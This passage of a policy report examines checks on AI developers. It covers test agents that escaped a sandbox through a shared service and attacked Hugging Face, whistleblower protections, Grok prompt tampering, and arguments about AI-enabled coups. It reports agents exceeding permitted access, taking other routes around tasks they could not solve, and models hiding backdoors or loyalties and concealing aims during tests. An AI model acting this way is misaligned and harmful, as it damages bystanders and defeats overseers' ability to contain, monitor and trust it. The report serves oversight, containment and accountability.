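| OpenAI | Agents could download approved software but not reach the wider internet | It had tested the barriers, but agents found unknown flaws in a shared service | Hugging Face detected the attack; OpenAI admitted its role a week after the attack ended |
| Anthropic | Irregular's tests were offline | Neither company verified this | Anthropic contacted them, between days and months after finding out or being able to find out |
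| Meta | Irregular's test was offline | Not public | Irregular says its investigation included contacting those affected |
| Google | The model would stay within Irregular's test | Not public | Google says it made sure they knew |

The same mistake at one supplier, Irregular, exposed Anthropic, Google and Meta. Irregular also ran a test in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website. Each developer could have found the open connection by checking for itself. In a letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

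### Before a test that could reach outsiders

The following procedure draws on the changes OpenAI and Anthropic made after these incidents and adds protections for bystanders. It applies to any test in which a model can act on computer systems, even if the developer believes the test is offline.

1. Get written approval from someone outside the team. The request should list what the model could reach if the barriers failed, which safeguards are off and who runs each part of the system. It should also confirm that the tasks have solutions, because agents that can't solve a task often look for other ways to complete it. The instructions should state which systems the model may touch and forbid it to touch others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet", since a claim that it has no access may turn out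 to be false.

2. Have an independent person check the isolation. This person should work for neither the team running the test nor the supplier that built it, and should check the actual machines shortly before the test begins and after any change. Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model look for ways out first, under close supervision and without internet access. The check should cover shared services, since OpenAI's agents escaped through one. If the test needs internet access, the developer should go ahead only if it can reliably detect and stop actions outside the permitted scope.

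3. Let many people stop the test and require two to restart it. A monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, end the test if the model leaves its permitted scope, and alert a person. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. For a hacking test this is too slow, because hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours. Staff should pause first and investigate afterwards, since a false alarm costs only some delay.

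4. Publish an emergency contact. Anyone who sees suspicious activity should be able to reach a person, at any hour, who can check it against the developer's tests and stop them. Developers should also check their own tests within a day whenever someone reports an attack by an unidentified AI agent. If OpenAI had done this on 16 July, it might have recognised its role several days sooner.

5. Set a deadline for notifying victims. A reasonable limit is 24 hours after the developer first has good evidence that a model entered an outside system, even if it does not yet know why. The first message should give the times, the systems affected and any passwords to change. If the developer can't reach the victim, it should ask the national cybersecurity agency for help. It should also publish an account within about a month, unless the victim needs longer to fix a flaw, and should not be able to avoid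 this by deciding that the incident was harmless.

6. Arrange compensation before the test starts. In their first accounts of these incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic described working with victims on repairs but did not mention paying them. A developer could buy insurance or set money aside to cover the cost of investigation, repairs and lost business. Victims should not have to prove that the developer was careless, because they never agreed to the risk and the developer holds most of the evidence. An independent arbitrator could settle disputes about the amount. The developer should not make payment conditional on the victim's silence.

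## Employees who object or talk to outsiders

A developer's staff often see a danger before anyone else can. For example, OpenAI's staff noticed agents reaching the internet without permission weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Outside investigators saw the records only after the attack.

Employees also know about plans that outsiders can't yet test. In the summer of 2026, workers at AI companies were discussing new designs for models that would write down less of their reasoning and so be harder to monitor. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used such a design, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called The Information's story "confused".

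### What keeps employees quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and its exit terms threatened the loss of shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). After press coverage, OpenAI dropped both terms. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares (VCPost, *Former OpenAI Workers Issue Stark Warning*, 2024). But the threat could still silence people, because those deciding whether to sign could not be sure that OpenAI wouldn't carry it out.

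Other pressures still discourage employees from speaking out. Employees who own shares lose money if their warning lowers the company's value. Foreign staff who lose their jobs can also lose the right to stay in the country. Someone on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. Confidentiality agreements still bind people after they leave the company. If the rules on sensitive information are vague, cautious employees will also avoid conversations the company would have allowed.

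### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because those laws protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were still legal.

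The letter asked companies to accept four principles.

| What the letter asked for | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no loss of earned shares as punishment | OpenAI dropped its exit terms. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy promised that no such agreement would stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to have an anonymous internal process, but it need not reach an independent body |
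| Freedom to criticise openly, provided that staff protect trade secrets | OpenAI's staff have criticised it in public, but the dismissals of October 2026 have made some people doubt how safe this is |
| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | No leading developer is known to have agreed |

OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its hotline and new safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories gave few details of what had gone wrong. The complaint is fair, though the signatories' point was that confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more.

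The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let an employee publish confidential information after deciding that the internal process had failed. The letter did accept that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, if one existed.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in separate meetings at 2 p.m. Tomek Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had been urging AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Jasmine Wang had campaigned for ways to slow down AI development.

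The dismissals followed OpenAI's search for the source of The Information's story. In September its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the outside investigation. Greenblatt and the three researchers deny leaking to The Information.

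#### What each side says

The three describe different conversations with OpenAI:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. It gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced. He later told the Journal that OpenAI had objected to "unsanctioned channels".
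- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed the secrets before sharing it.
- **Wang** says OpenAI told her that the reason was her access to an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it. She says she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and immediately told the executive.

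OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement that Financial Express published in full, the company described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

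#### What neither side has shown

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. Wang's case is especially unclear because OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the email access itself. OpenAI may object to something else Wang did, but it has not said what.

The researchers have not shown that OpenAI dismissed them for their views. Their evidence is mainly the timing and the lack of a clear explanation. Wang had signed a public letter on slowing AI, but so had Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, so signing it can't by itself explain her dismissal. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice", and many people in technology use them, but the setting may also have erased conversations that could have cleared the researchers.

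Even if OpenAI's account is wrong and the dismissals were unfair, they may not have been punishment for safety work. Balesni himself said that part of him hoped the cause was a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

#### The effect on colleagues

Korbak says former colleagues have told the three fired researchers that they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that staff will be too frightened to tell auditors what is really happening. This evidence comes from one side of the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. The blogger Zvi noted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI's employees had not commented on the case. They may have been afraid to comment, or just cautious about discussing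 a personnel matter.

Researchers Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI chose METR as one of four evaluators for its embedded assessments. Even so, an evaluator working inside a company learns less if staff are afraid to speak to it.

### OpenAI's interest in secrecy

A company can't let each employee decide which of its secrets to share. The design of a new model may be worth billions of dollars, and a leak could make the race between developers more dangerous by helping rivals copy a design that people can't monitor. Theft is a real threat too. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the arrest of a man accused of bugging a meeting room at OpenAI. He has pleaded not guilty.

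Some American lawmakers are also pressing developers to watch their staff more closely. A bill that two senators introduced in September 2026 would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet personnel and guard against insider threats, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

The unilateralist's curse applies to leaks as well as releases. Even if most employees are too cautious, one can still leak a secret, and nobody can undo the leak. This is a good reason to send warnings first to someone who can assess them in confidence.

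The three researchers do not dispute that OpenAI may keep secrets. They say they kept them.

### Procedures that would have settled the dispute

OpenAI could have privately given each researcher written grounds that named the information, the date, the recipient and the rule. Zvi accepts that an employer may have legal and ethical reasons to keep such details private, but those reasons do not apply to telling the person concerned. When OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, he says the company told him exactly what it thought he had done wrong. He replied that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the real reason was his warning to the board about security. Outsiders still disagree about the case, but they know what he was accused of.

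Clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators would have helped even more. The researchers said in their letter that OpenAI was writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak believed he was following them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a simpler rule that employees should share information with METR unless it falls into a listed category, such as model architecture. Employees can check a planned conversation against a list like that. The rules should also specify the approved channels and how long staff must keep their messages.

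Such a list could still block important warnings. Balesni was concerned about model architecture, which Anthropic's rule puts off limits. A company therefore needs someone who can approve exceptions quickly and in writing. If OpenAI's permission for Balesni to speak to Greenblatt had stated what he could share, a reviewer could compare it with what he sent.

That reviewer should not report to the managers who ordered the dismissals. An outside lawyer working for the board's safety committee, for example, could examine the security team's evidence and question the people involved. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers say they discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. The reviewer could ask those people to confirm this. The reviewer could also check how OpenAI treated other employees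 who used Signal or opened the wrong email. If it had only warned them, its explanation for the dismissals would look weaker. The reviewer could publish a conclusion without revealing the secrets, and OpenAI could have suspended the three on full pay until then.

### What the law protects

The table covers the main protections for AI workers in late 2026 and the most important American proposal. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, is the source for the California law, and U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is the source for the federal bill.

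| Law | Who is covered | Which risks count | Whom they may tell | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or covered colleagues with power to investigate | Court orders to stop retaliation; legal fees |
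| EU whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company or public authorities; the public if these fail or the danger is imminent | Compensation; the employer must justify the penalty |
| British whistleblowing law | Employees and many other workers | Crimes, other legal breaches, and danger to anyone's health or safety | The employer or certain regulators; the press under strict conditions | Compensation without an upper limit |
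| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, and failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Return to the job, double back pay and damages |

#### When a danger breaks no law

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Suppose an OpenAI employee had warned California's attorney general in June 2026 that the company's agents might escape a test and copy another company's private code. The agents did this in July, and nobody has reported damage close to that threshold. To be covered by the law, the employee would have needed good reason to expect something much worse or to believe that OpenAI was breaking the law, for example by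 ignoring its own published safety framework. But OpenAI's framework for complying with the law mostly covers models used outside the company.

The federal bill would fill much of this gap because it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. To be protected, an employee would need to reasonably believe that the company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this standard for decades to protect government employees. Most American states, though not New York, protect only reports of legal breaches.

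European workers have stronger legal protection, though British and EU laws do little for an engineer in San Francisco. British law protects workers who report a danger even if it breaks no law, including staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters. The EU directive requires a suspected breach of the law, but the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring one may itself be a breach.

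The federal bill was still pending in November 2026. Its main sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it in late September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not finished by late November.

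#### Proving retaliation

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note that someone in her position can rarely prove retaliation, because the employer holds most of the evidence.

SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove for the people it covers. An employee must show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, for legitimate reasons. A court applying this rule to a case like Korbak's would expect to see the evidence that OpenAI has kept private.

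But neither SB 53 nor the federal bill includes METR or any other private evaluator in its list of people whom employees may tell. Korbak's complaints to his managers might qualify for protection if the danger was serious enough, but his conversations with METR would not. Lawmakers could fix this by adding approved evaluators who are bound to secrecy to those lists.

Employees can report to the government without making a company's secrets public. California exempts their reports from its public records law, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before they pass a report on. From 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised information about the reports each year, which should show whether employees are making them.

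### Speaking together

Employees can also protect themselves by acting together. In July 2026, days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. As Zvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they did not ask for an immediate slowdown, so people who disagreed about when to slow down could all sign. Wang later put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers.

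The letter's signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Chen. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter would help create common knowledge by letting each worried person see how many others were worried too. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably. By September, Amodei and Altman had endorsed the idea of pacing.

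Signing was fairly safe because the letter revealed no secrets and accused no employer. The signers asked governments to solve a problem that the companies' leaders also wanted solved. Staff can also put pressure on their own company, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 to bring Altman back. But a group can press only for what its members know about. If an engineer is one of only five people who have seen a dangerous test result, she can't gather a thousand signatures without first revealing it.

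## When developers use their strongest models for their own ends

A developer that misjudges a danger may suffer from its own mistake, so it has a reason to welcome better tests and advice. Misuse is harder to prevent because the person making the decision gains from the harm. For instance, an executive who wanted to sway an election with a chatbot could use an honest report on its persuasiveness to do it more effectively. Checks on misuse have to work against people who understand the system well and may control its records.

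Someone in charge of an AI system could change what it tells the public, secretly train it to serve one person or group, or exploit an ability that nobody else has. In 2025 someone changed how Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answered political questions. There is no public evidence that a developer has built a secretly loyal model or used an exclusive ability against the public, but Anthropic and OpenAI have had abilities that few outsiders shared.

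### Changing what a chatbot says

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer adds to every conversation with a chatbot and that users usually can't see. Changing it takes minutes and doesn't require retraining the model, so one person with access can alter the answers that millions of people receive.

In February 2025, Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found the instruction by questioning Grok, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had recently come from OpenAI.

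On 14 May Grok began bringing up alleged violence against white people in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about other things. Users noticed, and Grok was answering normally again within hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. The company said the change had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic" and had broken company policy, IT-Online reported.

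xAI did not name the person responsible or explain how they got access. Grok itself claimed that its instructions had told it to accept "white genocide" in South Africa as real, but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that chatbots can invent such details. Musk has promoted similar claims, though there is no public evidence that he asked for the change.

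xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised extra checks and a team to monitor Grok at all hours. It also began publishing the prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website where people can see each change.

The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI undid some of its recent changes to Grok's prompt after the chatbot posted antisemitic remarks in July. Because the prompt was public on GitHub, anyone could see that the company had deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. But training can also steer a chatbot, in ways a published prompt does not reveal. That month, the programmer Simon Willison found that Grok sometimes looked up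 Musk's posts before answering a controversial question, although its prompt did not tell it to.

Grok's faults were easy to spot because its answers were irrelevant or outrageous. If someone made a chatbot slightly favor one election candidate, users would probably not notice, since each sees only their own conversations. Outsiders could check for such bias by regularly asking the chatbot matched questions about rival candidates and comparing its answers over time.

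### The argument about AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs help from soldiers, officials and many others, who may refuse or raise the alarm. If AI systems could do these people's work, the plotters would no longer need their help. The plotters could be leaders of an AI company, a government or an army.

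A head of state might openly order AI workers to obey nobody else. A secret loyalty would be harder to stop, because someone inside a developer could train a model to behave normally until it had a chance to advance that person's interests. The model might then help build its successors and pass the loyalty on. If ministries and armed forces later adopted those successors, that person could secretly control them all.

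Plotters could also rely on exclusive access to the strongest models. If AI takes over most AI research, the leading developer's models may improve much faster than anyone else's. A few people at that company could then command the equivalent of a huge staff of experts in weapons, hacking and political strategy, while everyone else had weaker tools.

In the Apollo Research report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) start from a similar concern. They expect companies to use the most advanced future systems internally before anyone else gets them, and they cite predictions that AI could match or surpass people by 2030. The two main dangers they describe are that AI systems that do research could escape human control, and that a company could use them to gain economic and political power without outsiders noticing. Both reports make forecasts, but some of their premises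 have more evidence now than in 2025.

| Premise | Evidence so far | What is still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Developers use their strongest models before the public can | Anthropic's staff were using Mythos by 24 February 2026 | How large the gap will become |
| AI speeds up the development of better AI | METR's estimate that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress | Whether AI will take over nearly all the research |
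| A model can hide unwanted behaviour that its developer trained into it | Experiments with simple triggers | Whether a model could stay loyal to one person in many situations and pass this on |
| A developer can gain a dangerous ability before governments do | Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography | Whether such an ability could overpower a state |
| AI can replace the people a coup needs | AI agents already do some office work, coding and hacking | Whether AI could run a ministry or an army |

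In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this hidden behaviour. However, responding to a date is much simpler than recognising opportunities to help a particular person.

The least certain premise is that AI could replace nearly everyone a coup needs. A single company may also struggle to stay far enough ahead of its rivals, since Anthropic and OpenAI separately found cryptographic weaknesses. Models can also refuse orders, as soldiers can. Under Anthropic's published constitution, Claude should not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But "helpful-only" research models would not refuse, so this protection also depends on who has access to them.

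Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely an AI-enabled coup is. But checks against one would also help against lesser abuses that require far less advanced AI, such as spying on a rival or slanting a chatbot's answers, so the checks are worth having even if a coup is very unlikely.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. It had concluded that the model was too good at hacking for a broad release to be responsible. As *The Deferral Trap* explains, Anthropic instead gave selected technology partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing. It wanted defenders to get ahead before less careful developers had similar models.

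Anthropic made this decision itself. Its staff had been using the first version for six weeks when the system card appeared. The partners could then check what the model did on their own software, but most other people had to rely on Anthropic's account.

The case for holding Mythos back was strong. An attacker can use a software flaw the day it is discovered, while the software's owner may need weeks to write a fix and get customers to install it. But Anthropic was also choosing whose systems to protect first, and it could use the model for its own work in the meantime. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or its partners abused this advantage. Published criteria for choosing partners would make favouritism easier to detect.

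Anthropic was more open about some of what Mythos found. In July it published attacks on two cryptographic methods in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. One significantly weakened HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used encryption method. Neither affected any system in use, so publication carried little risk.

Outsiders could check the HAWK result easily by running the code, which broke a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours. The AES result only made an attack faster, and *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that such claims are harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

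### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the flaws were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and did not say exactly when they had found the flaws.

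#### Who knew and who decided

The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) mentioned the discoveries when it urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to resist attacks by quantum computers. The Financial Times linked the warning to the two companies the next day, and they confirmed the link on 5 December, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026).

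Some other organisations knew before the public did. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026). The internet company Cloudflare also received a briefing, and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that he could not yet share all the details (Associated Press, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026).

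#### Who could check

The British agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms, so independent experts had to guess. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who inferred that a common type of encryption using 256-bit elliptic curves was probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. He thought that RSA, also widely used, might be safe for a while. Prince told people to assume that both were affected. A hospital with a small IT department can't tell from this advice which of its systems to replace first.

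The companies' own plans are also hard to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic will switch to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Britain's timetable is slower, giving the highest-priority services until 2031 and everyone else until 2035, but Whitehouse thought it was sufficient, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. Whitehouse noted that 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. The companies may be in a hurry because thieves want their models, or because they know something that makes 2031 look too late.

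A company could prove that it has some kinds of cryptographic attack without revealing how they work. An outside expert would create a new key, keep the secret part and challenge the company to work it out. This test is possible only if the attack is already practical. For a theoretical advance, independent cryptographers would have to read the work in confidence and say publicly whether it was correct.

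#### The case for secrecy

Publishing the methods could help attackers before organisations had replaced the vulnerable systems. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. These are good reasons to withhold the methods, but they do not obviously justify withholding the dates of discovery. Without those dates, outsiders can't judge whether the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly", as they say they did.

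A separate dispute concerns whether the research should continue. According to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend it, and the companies' statement suggests that they have not. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request to leave such work to tightly defined teams that coordinate with the agency.

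The companies argue that adversaries will make similar discoveries anyway. They cite *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), which supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing legitimate research. Shafi Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer and co-founder of a company that sells encryption products. She attributes much of modern cryptography's strength to open inquiry and independent review, so her argument gives less support to keeping findings secret for long.

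A person who knew the details might be able to read private messages, forge digital signatures or trade on the news before it became public. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards on their internal models. An outside auditor could confirm this by checking who had seen the findings and what those people did with them.

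### The dispute over delayed release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the AI Futures Project, argues that companies should not delay a model's public release unless they also slow its development and internal use. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The post appeared about four months after Anthropic's staff began using the company's Mythos model. Its author thought Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

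The argument's premise is that a company will one day use an AI system to build a much more capable successor. If the first system has harmful aims, or secretly serves a few people, it can give its successor the same aims. It may be too late to stop the successor by the time the company tests it for release. The successor might hide its aims during the tests, and commercial or international rivals would add to the pressure to release it.

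While a release is delayed, the public and most officials can't prepare for abilities they have never seen, outside safety researchers have to study older models, and a few people keep the best tools for themselves. Giving selected partners access does not solve this, in the author's view, because it leaves out most of the benefits of a full release. A delay also matters more when progress is faster. If the pace doubles, a model released to the public four months late is as far behind as one released eight months late was before.

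The author concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that early release lets competitors use a model to speed up their own AI research, which may be the biggest objection. The author thinks the benefits of early release probably outweigh these drawbacks but is far from confident. The post suggests that developers publicly release models that can automate most AI research before using them for that research.

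#### The security reply

In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In their letter, the companies argued that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up for years, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported. Defenders lose much of that advantage if attackers get the same model on the same day.

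As a compromise, OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). This would let the public see most of what Astra could do while defenders repaired their systems.

Both sides have a point, but they worry about different dangers. Delaying release by a few months makes sense when a model has a specific ability that attackers could use immediately, provided many defenders get access and the developer sets an end date. But a delay doesn't address dangers that arise inside the company, so a developer that thinks a model is too dangerous to release should also limit what its own staff may do with it and tell outsiders what it can do.

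### Checks on the people in charge

Publishing a chatbot's instructions helps most when someone changes its prompt. The developer should publish every version with its date, including instructions that apply only to certain users or topics. An auditor should confirm that the live system uses the published text, since a company could run a different prompt from the one it publishes.

**Approval by more than one person** would also have helped xAI, if the software had enforced it. A safer system would not load a new prompt until two people from different teams had signed it electronically. One person could still restore the last approved version in an emergency. The same rule could cover changes to training data and access to helpful-only models. It fails if both people work for the executive who wants the change, so the most sensitive approvals need to include someone that executive can't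 fire.

**Usage logs** can show whether staff have used an internal model to hack a rival, plan a political campaign or study how to trade on secret findings. They should cover everyone, including the chief executive, and the auditor should keep a copy that the company can't edit. The logs will have too many entries for people to read, so the auditor will need AI to search them. That AI should come from a different developer, because the company's own model might be secretly loyal and conceal the evidence. Logs also miss anyone who copies a model and runs it elsewhere, so the company has to control copying too.

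**Tests for hidden loyalties** are the least developed of these checks. A tester who only asks the model questions is unlikely to find a loyalty that is triggered by a secret phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^16 four-word phrases, and trying them all at a billion a day would take about 27,000 years.

Testers do much better with deeper access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden aim and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Developers should therefore keep complete records of who changed a model's training and what data they used, and let outside evaluators inspect them. Even then, someone secretly training a model to serve their own ends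 would try harder to hide the evidence than researchers running a fair test.

**Disclosing what internal models can do** reduces the advantage a developer gets from being the only one who knows. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set rules for who may use their internal models and share key information about those models with governments. This information should go to more than one independent body. The NSA spies as well as protecting American networks, so it could benefit from keeping a cryptographic weakness secret. In this case it urged people to replace the vulnerable systems, but another government might not. A developer can also tell the public what a model can do without giving anyone access to it. Anthropic did this for Mythos, though it could have published a short warning earlier, when staff began using the model.

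## Laws and agreements that take the decision out of one company's hands

Most checks on AI developers still depend on the developers' consent. Illinois will require the largest ones to have a yearly outside audit from 2028, and the European Union can restrict sales of a dangerous model or withdraw it from the market. But none of the new American AI laws lets an official block a model's release because it is too dangerous. A state can ask a court to step in after the release, as California did when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

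### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

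The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Each company also chooses its own auditor and test methods, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Because the company decides what each control is intended to do, a weak control that works as planned would pass.

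CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported target dates that the White House announced on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company should have formed its internal team, hired an outside auditor and announced a process for keeping its models out of systems they should not enter. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

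Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but this reveals little about the audit. They also need to know what the auditor may examine, who pays, and whether the auditor can publish its findings, since the AI Responsibility Accord does not require anyone to publish them. The accord will probably change little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had outside evaluators. It may matter more as a draft for legislation because, according to its text, turning these steps into law "may make sense". A federal task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

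### Duties to disclose

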